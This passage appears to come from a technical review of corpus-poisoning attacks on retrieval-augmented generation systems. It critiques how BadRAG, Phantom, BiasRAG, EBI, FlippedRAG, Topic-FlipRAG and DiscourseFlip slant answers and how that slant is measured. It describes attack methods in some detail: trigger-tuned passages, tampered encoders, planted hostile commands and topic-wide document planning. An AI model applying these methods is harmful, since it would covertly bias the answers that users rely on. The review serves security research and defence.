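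That is strong agreement with GPT-5.2, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is right. If the encoder and GPT-5.2 both misclassified angry language as opposition, they would agree and both be wrong. Wu and Saxena write that Topic-FlipRAG had already validated this kind of model scoring against human annotation, but the Topic-FlipRAG preprint describes no such comparison and justifies its choice of judge by the model's large size. That judge was also a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, which sorted answers into three categories.

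The correlation also depends only on the order of passages, so it doesn't show that a shift of 0.2 means the same amount of persuasion on two questions, or even at two points on the same line. It doesn't show that the score works as well for generated answers either, which are often more hedged than the passages they draw on.

### Checking the judge

Yang and colleagues did check their judge, GPT-5-mini, against labels that a person had reviewed. It agreed on 45 of 50 answers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

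κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 90%, a kappa of 0.85 implies chance agreement of about one-third, which is what three equally common labels would produce. The sample is only fifty answers, so the rough 95% interval for the agreement rate is wide, from 79% to 96%.

The reference labels weren't fully independent either. A model proposed them, and one author then reviewed them in a file that didn't include GPT-5-mini's labels. Reviewers tend to accept a suggested label when in doubt, so errors shared by both models could survive the review.

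All 50 answers also came from the clean system. This is the biggest gap, because comparing scores from before and after an attack mostly cancels errors that are equally common in both, but not errors that the attack causes. If 40% of attacked answers are neutral, and the judge labels a tenth of those as supporting because they sound favourable, the stance score rises by 0.04 without any change in stance. A better check would have people label clean and attacked answers in random order, without knowing which were which.

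Yang and colleagues used a judge from a different model family than the generator. This is sensible because a model might systematically misread its own style, but it doesn't rule out errors common to many models.

### The clean system or an even split

Wu and Saxena measure bias in an answer as the change from the clean system:

bias = PS(answer with injected passages) − PS(answer without them)

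Nobody has to decide what a neutral answer would look like, which helps on questions where people disagree about what neutrality means. Yang and colleagues mainly measure distance from an even split, which is the absolute value of the stance score. A defence succeeds if it brings the score closer to 0.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a clean system answers ten questions about the safety of a well-tested vaccine. Nine answers call it safe and one is neutral, for a score of 0.9. After an attack, four answers call it safe, three are neutral and three call it unsafe, for a score of 0.1. The answers have shifted by 0.8 towards the attacker's position when measured against the clean system, but they have become much more balanced when measured against an even split. The first conclusion is clearly better here. Yang and colleagues test only controversial questions with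 real arguments on both sides, where an even split is easier to defend as a baseline.

In their weakest attack in favour of the stated positions, the stance score was +0.115, with a 95% interval from +0.014 to +0.215. They count this as a detectable lean because the interval excludes 0. But the interval includes +0.043, the score of their clean system, so it doesn't on its own show that the attack moved the system from where it started. The comparison with the clean score is rough, because that score has its own uncertainty and comes from older answers by a model whose exact version nobody recorded. Their strongest attack scored +0.373, which is far enough from both 0 and +0.043 that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

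Comparing answers with those of a clean system is hard outside the laboratory, because nobody has a copy of the web without the attackers' passages. If advocates flooded a corpus before anyone measured it, their slant becomes part of the baseline. A batch of honest new articles can also shift the answers exactly as an attack would. Wu and Saxena consider interference wrong when it is covert and unauthorised, but their formula can't detect whether it is, so someone has to know where the passages came from.

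Language models don't split evenly between two sides by default either, even without an attacker. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by language models with human essays on the same public debates. In debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of the models' essays supported the proposition and 34.5% opposed it, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% of the human essays. Converted to stance scores, the averages were about +0.22 for the models and +0.07 for the humans. The models took a strong stance in 63.4% of their essays, compared with 76.1% for the humans.

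These figures don't measure political slant, because a proposition can come from the left or the right. A system that supports five left-wing propositions and opposes five right-wing ones has a stance score of 0. To measure political slant, a researcher has to record which side favours each proposition and reverse the sign of the scores for one side's propositions.

It also helps to know how much of a lean comes from the model and how much from the documents. *MillStone* (2025) has a good design for this. It tests a model on neutrally worded questions under four conditions: with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with a three-to-one mix and with equal numbers for each side. If a model leans towards the tram when given no arguments, the documents aren't responsible. A lean that appears only with equal numbers of arguments could mean that one side's arguments are stronger, or just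 that they have more effect on the model. A RAG study could easily add these conditions to the usual comparison between clean and attacked systems.

### How many questions are enough

Even a perfect judge would give a slightly different score for a different set of questions. For independent questions, the 95% interval extends on each side of the score by about

1.96 × √(variance of the codes / number of questions)

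If 30% of answers support a position, 30% oppose it and the rest are neutral, the variance is 0.6. With 210 questions, the interval is about ±0.10. With ten questions, it is ±0.48, so the interval around the starting score of 0 includes the 0.44 from the earlier tram example. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 920 questions.

Questions in real tests are rarely independent. Yang and colleagues asked five about each of 42 topics, and the same few injected documents could affect all five answers. In the worst case, where the five answers always agree, 210 questions give only as much information as 42, and the interval widens to about ±0.23. To allow for this, they used a method called the bootstrap. They drew 42 topics at random with replacement, keeping each topic's questions together, and recalculated the score. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the recalculated scores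 as the interval. For the attacks in their main experiment, the intervals extended 0.10 to 0.11 on each side. A test of this size could easily miss an attack that shifts the stance score by only 0.05.

Pairing by question also helps here, because it removes differences between questions that are the same in both conditions. Suppose an attack moves 20% of 210 answers one step towards the target and leaves the rest unchanged. If the questions are independent, pairing gives an interval of about ±0.05 around the average change of 0.2. Using two separate sets of 210 questions would give about ±0.15. In practice, pairing helps less than this because answers also vary at random. When Yang and colleagues compared their defended and undefended systems under the strongest attack in favour of the stated positions, pairing gave an interval of about ±0.12, compared with roughly ±0.14 if the two scores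 had been independent.

Asking each question several times also reduces random variation. Wu and Saxena generated three answers per question from the same passages. Repetition can't make up for a narrow set of questions, though. A thousand answers about Orrin's tram would give a precise score for how answers lean on the tram, but almost no evidence about how they lean on vaccines.

### Measuring emphasis

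None of these measures is built to detect an answer that keeps its tone and stance but gives most of its space to one side. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a method that comes closer. It uses a list of key points for each topic, and a model judge decides whether an answer asserts each point, mentions it only to refute it or leaves it out. Coverage is then the share of key points asserted:

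coverage = key points asserted / all key points on the topic

Keeping refuted points separate is important for detecting slant, because an answer that mentions the tram's shorter journey only to dismiss it hasn't presented it as a reason to build.

Coverage can reveal a lean only if it is calculated separately for each side. Suppose the tram debate has three key points on each side. The clean answer asserts two from each, and the attacked answer asserts one in favour and all three against. Both answers have an overall coverage of 4/6, or 67%. But the clean answer covers 67% of the points on each side, while the attacked answer covers 33% of those in favour and 100% of those against.

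Order matters too, since a reader may stop after the first paragraph. A simple approach gives the first of four points a weight of 4, the next 3, then 2 and 1. If the clean answer alternates between the sides and starts with a point in favour, the favourable points get 6 of the total weight of 10. If the attacked answer leaves its only favourable point until last, that side gets 1. The weights are arbitrary, so a researcher should fix them before looking at the answers. Counting the words spent on each side would also detect the slant in an answer with four sentences about the closed street and half a sentence about the shorter trip.

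These comparisons have to hold length constant, because a short answer must leave something out. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* records how often each model asserts each point under different length conditions. Low coverage may also reflect the clean system's own habits. *Argument Collapse* examines 195 New York Times debates and finds that 65.3% of the main arguments in human essays were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' default essays. If models already repeat the same few arguments, low coverage in an answer is weak evidence that anyone planted material.

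Yang and colleagues used a looser measure, in which GPT-5.4 rated argument coverage from 1 to 5. The ratings considered only arguments found in the passages supplied by the two systems under comparison. An argument missing from both sets therefore couldn't lower the score, which is a serious limitation if injected passages have removed it from both. Yang and colleagues applied the measure only to answers from an unpoisoned corpus, where the ratings were higher with their defence than without it. On the same 49 pairs of answers, two human raters also found higher coverage with the defence, but their ratings rose by only 0.35 and 0.43 points, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.4.

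Operators are more likely to be tracking faithfulness, which measures how consistent an answer is with the passages that the generator received. RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic tests for RAG systems, includes a faithfulness score. Yang and colleagues point out that an answer can faithfully restate one-sided passages and still do well on these tests. Faithfulness is often calculated as the share of an answer's claims that the passages support. If all five retrieved passages oppose the tram, an answer that repeats four of their claims scores 100%. If the generator adds from its own knowledge that the tram would shorten the trip to the harbour, the answer becomes more balanced, but its score falls to 4/5, or 80%.

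## Slanted passages that surface only for chosen words

An attacker can slant answers about one subject and leave the rest alone by tying injected passages to particular trigger words. BadRAG, the 2024 attack that gave the selective-fact attack its name, makes a passage rank highly only for questions that contain a trigger, and fills that passage with slanted material from real articles. Xue and colleagues tested it on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 2. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are best treated as historical.

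### From a topic to a few passages

People use different words to ask about the same subject, so Xue and colleagues start by collecting terms that appear often in news coverage or Wikipedia entries about it. Their triggers for the Republican Party include "Trump", "Red States" and "Pro-Life", and one test on Donald Trump used 40 keywords. For Orrin's tram, an attacker might list "tram", "light rail" and "harbour line". A resident who asks how people should get to the waterfront uses none of these words, so they may never see the slant.

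The attacker then tunes a passage on questions with and without the trigger. Let s(x) be the dot product of the passage's embedding and the embedding of question x. For a question q and a trigger t, BadRAG tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log [ exp(s(q + t)) / ( exp(s(q + t)) + Σ exp(s(qᵢ)) ) ]

Here q + t is the question with the trigger added, the sum runs over a set of questions without the trigger, and the attacker averages the loss over many questions. Researchers call this a contrastive objective because it rewards high similarity to triggered questions and low similarity to clean ones.

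Suppose a passage scores 3 with the triggered question and 1 with each of two clean questions. The fraction is about 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Adding 1 to all three scores leaves the loss at 0.24, so raising the passage's similarity to every question by the same amount does not reduce the loss. Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 2 widens the gap and cuts the loss to 0.04. With a dot product, an attacker can double every score by doubling the magnitude of the passage's embedding, which cosine similarity ignores.

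The formula leaves out the legitimate passages in the corpus, which the attacker may be unable to read. A passage can therefore be much closer to triggered questions than to clean ones, which gives it a very low loss, and still rank below legitimate passages on the subject.

Software reduces the loss by swapping words in the passage, using the retriever's parameters to estimate which swaps will help. This produces a short, meaningless prefix, which the attacker places in front of readable text. The whole passage doesn't look like an ordinary news article, even if every sentence in the readable part is true.

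Using a separate passage for each trigger would work but would require many passages. Xue and colleagues noticed that the passages tuned for some triggers had similar embeddings. This is to be expected, since questions about a "tram" and a "tramway" should also have similar embeddings, and a passage close to one set of questions will be close to the other. They clustered the passages, took the central passage of each cluster and tuned it again for all of that cluster's triggers.

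With merging, ten passages reached the top rank for 98.2% of triggered questions, compared with 29.6% for ten passages tuned on all the triggers at once. Without merging, 200 passages reached only 71.5%. Going from 50 to 200 added less than four points, perhaps because the extra passages mostly targeted triggers that were already covered.

Merging should work only if the clusters are tight. The merged objective averages exp(s) over the triggers in a cluster, and an average of exponentials depends mostly on its largest terms. Scores of 6 and 2 for two triggers give a higher average than scores of 5 and 5, so the tuning can favour a passage that works very well for one trigger and poorly for the other.

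### How often the passages surfaced

Xue and colleagues tested retrieval on three sets of questions, using triggers related to the Republican Party. The table gives the share of questions for which an injected passage ranked first.

| Retriever | Triggered, Natural Questions | Triggered, MS MARCO | Triggered, SQuAD | Clean, range over the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 0.05% to 0.21% |
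| ANCE | 61.6% | 16.3% | 63.9% | 0.03% to 0.14% |
| DPR | 13.9% | 22.8% | 21.6% | 0% to 0.06% |

With Contriever, the passages were very effective and very selective, but the test of selectivity was fairly easy. Xue and colleagues made triggered questions by inserting a trigger at a random position in an existing question, so a political term might appear in the middle of a question about a song. Without the trigger, the question usually had little to do with politics, so a passage about Republicans was unlikely to be retrieved. A harder test would use questions on neighbouring subjects. The researchers give the example of Joe Biden's immigration policy, which an attack on Trump should not affect, but they report no retrieval rate for such questions.

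BadRAG assumes that the attacker can read the target retriever's parameters, and this was apparently true for all three retrievers. The gap between Contriever and DPR therefore probably doesn't come from the attacker knowing one retriever but not the other. If the attacker did have access to all three, the gap shows that full knowledge of a retriever isn't always enough.

With DPR, the attack failed when genuine passages outranked the injected ones, which they usually did. Clean questions almost never retrieved an injected passage, so the contrast had worked. On SQuAD, an injected passage ranked first for 21.6% of triggered questions and reached the top 50 for 91.4%, but a generator that receives only five passages would not get most of the injected passages in the top 50. Training data may also matter, because DPR was trained on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS MARCO, and each was hardest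 to attack on the dataset it was trained on.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) provides much better evidence on how retrievers differ. It applies a stronger tuning method to nine retrievers and eight subjects, including vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter. Ben-Tov and Sharif tuned the passages on half of the real search questions about each subject and tested them on the other half, a more natural test than inserting words at random. With six of the nine retrievers, ten passages in a corpus of 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the test questions on average. Without tuning, a short hostile statement about the subject hardly ever surfaced.

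Contriever was exceptionally easy to attack. A single passage reached the top ten for every test question on a subject. When the attacker targeted search questions on all subjects with 100 passages, the success rate was 94% with Contriever and 1% with another retriever, MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers using dot products were generally more vulnerable, and that tuned passages had unusually large embeddings, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Among retrievers using cosine similarity, those that give even unrelated texts fairly similar embeddings tended to be easier to attack. Both patterns are correlations across a small number of retrievers. Still, an attack tested only on Contriever will look far more dangerous than it is for many other systems.

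Newer retrievers were also vulnerable. With ten passages per subject, the average success rate was 20% for Stella, 43% for Qwen3-Embedding and 53% for GTE-ModernBERT.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested passages tuned for one retriever on other retrievers. The passages rarely worked, except within a model family, such as Contriever and a further-trained version of it. An attacker who relies on a tuned prefix therefore needs to know the retriever, or at least a closely related one.

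### Steering sentiment with real articles

The attacker produces the readable part of each passage by filtering and condensing critical news articles about the target, or flattering articles if the goal is to make answers more favourable. Neither kind of passage contains an instruction to the generator to take a side.

ChatGPT wrote 300 open-ended questions on each of three subjects: Donald Trump, TikTok and "Chinese", which the researchers treat as a racial category. ChatGPT also rated each answer's sentiment towards the subject from −5 to +5, with scores below zero counted as negative and scores above zero as positive. The table compares answers from a clean corpus with answers after ten passages were injected.

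| Generator and subject | Negative answers, clean → hostile passages | Positive answers, clean → favourable passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Trump | 0.22% → 72.0% | 65.5% → 94.8% |
| GPT-4, TikTok | 3.01% → 79.2% | 61.9% → 91.0% |
| GPT-4, "Chinese" | 0% → 29.7% | 51.6% → 95.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, Trump | 0.03% → 52.5% | 23.3% → 88.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TikTok | 3.27% → 76.1% | 25.3% → 75.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, "Chinese" | 0% → 17.2% | 26.4% → 78.9% |
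| Llama 2, Trump | 0.46% → 67.2% | 61.9% → 92.7% |
| Llama 2, TikTok | 4.31% → 83.9% | 52.9% → 93.2% |
| Llama 2, "Chinese" | 0.16% → 36.9% | 31.4% → 71.3% |

The shifts are large and each has a clean baseline, so the passages almost certainly moved the answers. How far they moved them is less clear, because an answer rated −1 counts the same as one rated −5. In the prompt they list for generating answers, Xue and colleagues also ask for fewer than 100 words, and one or two hostile facts can easily make an answer that short sound negative overall.

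One negative answer out of 300 is 0.33%, so the 0.03% for Claude 3 is possible only if the researchers pooled at least ten rounds of answers, which they don't mention. They also don't report having people check ChatGPT's ratings.

Xue and colleagues describe ten poisoned passages as 0.04% of the corpus. That is about right for two of their smaller collections, which held roughly 23,000 passages each. But their Natural Questions corpus had 2.6 million passages, and ten of those would be about 0.0004%.

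In the abstract, Xue and colleagues link these results to the 98.2% retrieval rate, which came from Contriever. If the sentiment tests also used Contriever, the success rates were measured with the generator nearly always receiving an injected passage. With DPR on Natural Questions, an injected passage reached the top ten for only 16.9% of triggered questions. If 72% of the answers to those questions turned negative, the overall rate would be about 12%. The estimate is rough because the sentiment tests used different questions, but it shows how much the reported success rate depends on the retriever.

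Hostile passages barely lowered the rated quality of answers, from an average of 7.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale across the three models and three subjects. The largest fall was for GPT-4 on TikTok, from 8.02 to 7.41. ChatGPT rated helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, but not balance. An operator who monitored only a score like this would probably miss the attack.

### Why the articles worked

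When Xue and colleagues replaced the article-based passages about Trump with passages written to be hostile, only 4.19% of GPT-4's answers were negative. They attribute the low rate to GPT-4's safety training, which they think blocks offensive text but allows facts that were probably in the model's training data.

The experiment shows that the choice of text matters a great deal, but not why. The two sets of passages differed in truth and tone, and probably also in how much specific information they gave the generator. A better test would use four sets, with true and false claims each written in both measured and abusive language. To test the idea about training data, the researchers could have used articles published after the model's training ended.

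Other attacks suggest that truth wasn't the decisive difference. In PoisonedRAG, GPT-4 usually accepted invented claims written in calm, informative prose, so it couldn't generally reject false passages. Tone is a more likely explanation, though hostile text sometimes works too. In one test, Ben-Tov and Sharif used a chat application in which GPT-4o-mini answered questions about the Harry Potter books. They injected ten passages, each combining a hostile opinion of Harry with a tuned string. The passages surfaced for 13 of 20 questions, and the number of negative answers rose from zero to seven. The model therefore gave a negative answer about half the time it received a passage, even though the passages insulted Harry without offering evidence.

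Twenty questions is a small sample, and the 95% interval around 7 in 20 runs from about 18% to 57%. GPT-4o-mini is also a different model from the GPT-4 that Xue and colleagues tested. But the contrast with 4.19% fits a narrower version of their explanation, in which safety training makes a model resist abuse aimed at real people but not at fictional wizards.

Xue and colleagues also suggest two reasons why "Chinese" was the hardest subject to steer and TikTok the easiest. One is that models had seen a long, extensive discussion of race in training, while TikTok was relatively new. The other is that a subject is easier to slant when models have had less alignment (training to behave as developers intend) on it. If earlier coverage were what mattered, Trump should also have been hard to steer, but GPT-4's answers about him turned negative nearly as often as its answers about TikTok.

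The results for favourable passages help to separate the two explanations. Xue and colleagues write that favourable steering had less effect because clean answers were already often positive. This is true of most results for Trump and TikTok, but for "Chinese" the favourable passages had the larger effect on all three models. Favourable passages raised GPT-4's positive answers by 44 percentage points, while hostile ones raised its negative answers by 30. For Claude 3 the rises were 53 and 17 points. If training had simply made answers about the subject hard to change, the models should have resisted both kinds of passage. They resisted mainly the hostile kind, as one would expect of models trained not to disparage ethnic groups.

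That makes protection by safety training the more plausible explanation, but three subjects are too few to confirm it. Each subject had different articles, and some may have been more damning than others. "Chinese" is also an unusually broad word. If some of the 300 questions were about grammar or cooking, a hostile article about Chinese people would have had little bearing on the answer. The hostile passages may also have been retrieved less often for "Chinese" than for TikTok, but Xue and colleagues don't report retrieval rates by subject.

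### Commands and tampered retrievers

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) developed a similar attack at about the same time in *Phantom*. It needed only one injected document, which was retrieved when a question contained a name such as "LeBron James" or "Xbox". They found that the document needed a tuned string, because one that just repeated the trigger never reached the generator.

Instead of slanted facts, the document contained a command to write a hostile answer. Across three triggers and four small open models, the command produced hostile answers to 80% to 96% of questions, compared with none before the attack. For two of the models, it worked only with a second tuned string. The test questions were real searches that already contained the trigger, but each of the three runs used only 25 questions per trigger.

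The command made the answers open with a declaration of hatred for the target, so almost any reader would notice that something was wrong. Commands also worked less well on larger models. When Chaudhari and colleagues used one to make GPT-4 refuse to answer, it succeeded for 11% to 25% of questions. They didn't report testing hostile opinions on GPT-4, so their results can't be compared directly with BadRAG's 72%. Slanted facts do have an advantage over commands, because the generator is supposed to use facts from retrieved documents.

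Later work moved part of the attack into the retriever. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presented BiasRAG, an attack designed to make answers about one protected group, such as a religious minority, more prejudiced. The attacker first publishes a tampered version of the encoder that turns questions into embeddings and waits for developers to download it. After that, the attacker injects documents through web crawlers or other ordinary routes.

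This attacker has much more power than BadRAG's, who leaves the retriever untouched. The attacker trains the encoder with three goals. If a question contains the trigger and concerns the target group, its embedding should move towards prejudiced words. Triggered questions about other groups should still retrieve relevant documents, and so should questions about the target group that lack the trigger.

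BiasRAG's triggers are also less natural than BadRAG's. Users type BadRAG's trigger "Trump" when they want to know about Trump. BiasRAG mainly uses short, meaningless strings, so the attacker has to get one into a user's question, perhaps by hiding it in text that the user copies and pastes. Bagwe and colleagues suggest an ordinary phrase as a fallback, which would set off the attack more widely and make it easier to notice.

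The main text-generation test used DPR as the retriever and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator. For triggered questions about the target group, the share of answers containing words from a list of biased terms was 90 percentage points higher than in the clean system. The rise was 7 points for other groups and 22 points for the target group without the trigger, and a rise of 22 points is hard to call stealthy. In a question-answering test, the corresponding figures were 75, 13 and 15.

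These figures measure vocabulary, which is a poor guide to prejudice. The published list of stereotype words includes "witty", "punctual" and "compassionate". If the test used the whole list, an answer could count as biased because it called someone witty. Subtracting the clean system's rate accounts for how often such words normally appear, but it can't show whether the additional ones were insulting. Software tuned the injected documents to increase biased language. They weren't selected facts, so BiasRAG provides no evidence about how true statements can affect answers.

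The paper found that either half of the attack could bias the answers by itself, but only the combination made the bias depend strongly on the trigger. Without the tampered encoder, the rise was 59 points for triggered questions about the target group and 49 points for untriggered ones. Without the injected documents, the rises were 61 and 54 points.

Developers often train a downloaded encoder further on their own data, which might weaken the attack. After 10 or 20 steps of such training, the rise for triggered questions was about 60 points. That would be a substantial drop from 90 if the tests were otherwise comparable, but 20 steps is very little training, and the study doesn't show what a full round would do.

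An operator who finds and deletes BadRAG's injected passages removes the slant. In BiasRAG, the tampered encoder can apparently bias answers using documents already in the corpus. When the attribute was religion, the injected document reached the top five results for 73.5% of triggered questions, but the share of answers containing stereotype words rose by 85 percentage points. If both figures describe the same questions, at least 11% of them got a biased answer without an injected document in the top five.

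## Slanting a whole topic without trigger words

An attacker who relies on trigger words has to guess how people will phrase their questions, and BadRAG's attacker also needs access to the retriever's parameters. Later attacks drop both requirements. Their passages are retrieved for ordinary questions because they cover the same subject, and the attacks are designed for an unknown retriever. An attacker can publish new one-sided passages on a question, edit documents that already take a side, or spread slanted documents across related subjects.

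### Publishing the most extreme passages

Wu and Saxena designed Epistemic Bias Injection (EBI) for an attacker who can only publish. To slant answers about Orrin's tram, the attacker asks a language model for eight passages with different perspectives on the question. The attacker scores each passage's polarization, keeps the one with the highest or lowest score, and has the model write about ten more that take the same side with different evidence, framing and style. The attacker then discards any whose score differs too much from the original's and posts the rest on wikis, blogs or other pages that a crawler may collect.

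None of this involves the target system. In the experiments, the attacker scored passages with one encoder while the target searched with another. The passages contain no tuned strings. Wu and Saxena rely on earlier findings that retrievers tend to favour model-written text. A passage written to answer a question is also likely to resemble the question.

They also say the attacker needs no expertise, because picking the highest or lowest score takes no understanding of the debate. An attacker who wants a particular side still has to read a passage or two to see whether high or low scores favor it, but this is a minor obstacle.

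Wu and Saxena checked how many injected passages were both slanted in the intended direction and more relevant to the question than the genuine passages. The ranges below cover attacks in both directions.

| Questions | Relevant and slanted | Slanted but less relevant | Relevant but not slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open controversies (Wiki-Balance) | 86% to 88% | 10% to 12% | about 2% |
| Factual questions rewritten as open ones (HotpotQA) | 72% to 76% | about 4% | 20% to 24% |
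| Reddit discussions | 44% to 50% | 12% to 16% | 29% to 37% |

Most of the drop from the top row to the bottom comes from passages that failed to take a side, not from passages that failed to rank. This makes sense because the method depends on a real dispute. One of the rewritten questions, for example, asks how two film directors' backgrounds shaped their styles, which is hard to be strongly for or against.

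Injected passages could crowd out nearly everything else. On Wiki-Balance, relevant genuine passages normally took 64% of the top five places. Injecting a single passage cut that share by about 15%, roughly what one would expect if it took one of the five places. With more passages injected, the loss reached 98% at worst. Wu and Saxena's ratios imply that injected passages then held practically all five places.

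However, the injected passages had little competition. Wiki-Balance has 4,662 Wikipedia pages for 452 questions, or about ten per question, so ten injected passages equaled the number of genuine pages on a typical question. Those long encyclopedia articles also probably resemble a specific question less than a short text written to answer it. A corpus with two hundred newspaper columns about the tram would be harder to flood. Wu and Saxena also used only one retriever.

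Answers moved in the intended direction with all three generators in the study, including GPT-4.1. But the study used the same polarization score to choose the passages and to measure the change in the answers. If the score partly tracks writing style, it would exaggerate both the slant of the passages and the success of the attack.

### From one question to a whole topic

An attacker does not need to publish new text if the corpus already contains documents that support their side. The difficulty is getting the retriever to pick those documents. In FlippedRAG, Chen and colleagues do this one question at a time, using a stand-in for the hidden retriever.

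To build the stand-in, the attacker asks the target system to repeat the text it retrieved, then trains a small public ranking model on that text. The stand-ins were rough but useful, sharing 57% to 63% of their top ten results with the real retrievers. The attacker then uses the stand-in to tune a phrase of about 15 tokens, with a penalty for clumsy wording, and adds it to the start of documents that express the target stance. Chen and colleagues call this phrase a trigger, but it is part of the document and users never type it.

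They tested the attack on 30 controversies from ProCon, tuning three to ten documents for each and passing the top three results to the generator. With Llama 3 as generator and Contriever as retriever, the attack changed the answer as intended on 53% of the questions, whether the goal was support or opposition. With a newer retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, it succeeded on 30% when the goal was support and 40% when it was opposition. When they asked the clean system each question twice, 7% to 10% of the questions appeared to be successes, so chance explains only a small part of the attack's results.

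Copying the retriever helped only modestly. Averaged over four retrievers and both directions, the attack succeeded on 43% of questions when the attacker tuned phrases on a stand-in trained to copy the target, and on 31% when the attacker used the same public model without that training, a difference of about four questions in thirty.

Two cruder methods also did well. Passages that a language model wrote to support the target opinion, with nothing added to raise their ranking, succeeded on 37% to 40% of the questions. An EBI attacker does something similar, which suggests that such an attacker gets much of the effect without studying the retriever. PoisonedRAG's method of opening each passage with the question itself succeeded on 57% when the goal was support and 67% when it was opposition. In the same comparison, FlippedRAG succeeded on 63% for support and 53% for opposition, although the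 paper elsewhere gives 53% for what appears to be the same support test. With thirty questions, a difference of ten points is three answers, so FlippedRAG did not clearly beat the simpler attack.

FlippedRAG's advantage over PoisonedRAG is that its documents look more normal. Keywords made up 6% of the text in FlippedRAG's documents, compared with 18% in PoisonedRAG's and 4% in untouched ones.

A phrase tuned to one question is of limited use when residents ask about the tram in forty different ways. Topic-FlipRAG, which Gong and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, addresses this by editing a document to suit many questions on a topic while keeping its stance.

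A language model first reads all the questions and lists the points that matter across them, which for the tram might include fares, journey times and shop closures. It then finds the points that the document leaves out or barely mentions, and adds them by swapping words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. The edits may change at most 20% of the text and must keep its meaning close to the original. The model must also keep the whole document to the target stance, because the edited documents drifted towards neutrality without that constraint. The attacker keeps whichever version within these limits scores highest on a public ranking model, averaged across the questions, and adds ten tokens tuned on the same model.

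Gong and colleagues tested the attack on ProCon topics, with up to 40 model-written questions per topic. They edited the five documents on the target side that were least relevant to the questions, which made the test harder. The table gives results for the public ranking model that guided the edits and for three retrievers that the attacker had not used.

| Ranking model | Edited documents that rose in the ranking | Increase in the target stance's share of the top three |
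|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own | 75% to 79% | 37 to 45 points |
| Contriever | 49% to 52% | 22 to 26 points |
| ANCE | 42% to 46% | 20 to 21 points |
| DPR | 42% | 16 to 19 points |

The effect on unfamiliar retrievers was roughly half as large. With Contriever, the number of target-side passages among the three given to the generator rose by about 0.7.

The middle column is easy to misread, because a document can rise many places and still rank too low to reach the generator. In a separate test on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, 99% of the edited documents rose, by 521 places on average, but only 18% reached the top 50.

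With Contriever, the average stance variation, corrected for the difference between clean runs, was about 0.25, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for PoisonedRAG. The measure ignores direction, but the gains in the top three suggest that the answers probably moved towards the target. They clearly did on one topic that Gong and colleagues describe, whether binge-watching is good for you. Those answers were mixed at first and became mostly favourable or unfavourable, depending on the attacker's goal.

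The edits and the tuned tokens were much more effective together. In a test with Llama 3.1, the corrected variation was 0.10 with the edits alone, 0.12 with the tokens alone and 0.37 with both. Starting from the five most relevant documents instead of the least relevant, as a real attacker surely would, raised it to 0.44.

### Slanting the neighbouring subjects

An operator who expects someone to manipulate answers about the tram can monitor those answers. DiscourseFlip, published in June 2026, tries to get around this by slanting answers about related subjects. In Gong and colleagues' example, the attacker wants to shape opinion about whether AI stocks are a bubble. Slanted answers about Microsoft shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash can push a reader towards a conclusion that no single answer states.

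The paper's opening diagram shows an attacker who doesn't target the central question, but the method doesn't require this. The formal goal includes the central subject among those to slant, and the experiments don't exclude it. Each topic has about 146 subjects, so the central one hardly affects the averages, but the experiments don't separately test an attack that avoids it entirely.

There are many questions and only a few documents, so each document has to slant several answers and should not target the same ones as the others. Computer scientists call this a maximum coverage problem. Suppose an attacker wants to turn people against the tram, has six related questions to target, and can inject two documents.

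| Possible document | Questions it would shift |
|---|---|
| A: the tram's effect on the town centre and its finances | Parking, shops, council debt, property tax |
| B: getting around town | Bus fares, parking, shops |
| C: the town budget | Council debt, property tax, school repairs |

Documents B and C are the best pair because together they shift all six questions. Document A shifts the most on its own, but choosing it first limits the total to five, because it overlaps with both B and C. Checking every pair is easy with three candidates, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that exact solutions soon become impractical. The attacker's problem is harder still, because there is no list of candidates to choose from and nobody outside the target system can see in advance which answers a document will shift.

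DiscourseFlip approximates a solution by having a language model write one document at a time, each aimed at questions that the earlier ones missed. It links questions that retrieve similar documents or that a model judges to be causally or logically related, then divides the network into small clusters. Starting with the most central cluster not yet covered, the model drafts a passage and gives it to a stand-in generator as its only source. If too few of the answers take the target stance, the model revises the draft. Once enough do, it tries to extend the draft to a neighbouring cluster, and restores the earlier version if that fails. The argument can run to 500 tokens, and a final step changes up to 100 tokens to help the document rank higher in retrieval. On political topics, leaving out this final step cut the share of questions that retrieved an injected document from 33% to 16%.

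For the tests, GPT-5-mini expanded 40 topics in politics, sport, entertainment and society into networks of related subjects and wrote 5,843 questions about them. The corpus contained 679,402 pieces of text from web searches. Each attack could inject ten documents per topic, and the generator received five passages per question. The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 as generator. The other attacks are PoisonedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and UniC-RAG, which plants instructions.

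| Retriever | Questions with a DiscourseFlip document in the top five | Answers that moved towards the target | The same for the other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39% to 44% | 27% to 33% | 9% to 15% |
| DPR | 21% to 23% | 14% to 17% | 5% to 9% |
| Qwen embeddings | 13% to 16% | 12% to 14% | 4% to 7% |

Results with Qwen3 as generator were similar. Random variation probably accounts for 4 to 6 percentage points of the figures for Qwen embeddings. Allowing for that variation, DiscourseFlip moved roughly half to three-quarters of the answers when one of its documents was in the top five, with either BGE or Qwen embeddings. The retrievers differ mainly in how often they rank those documents in the top five.

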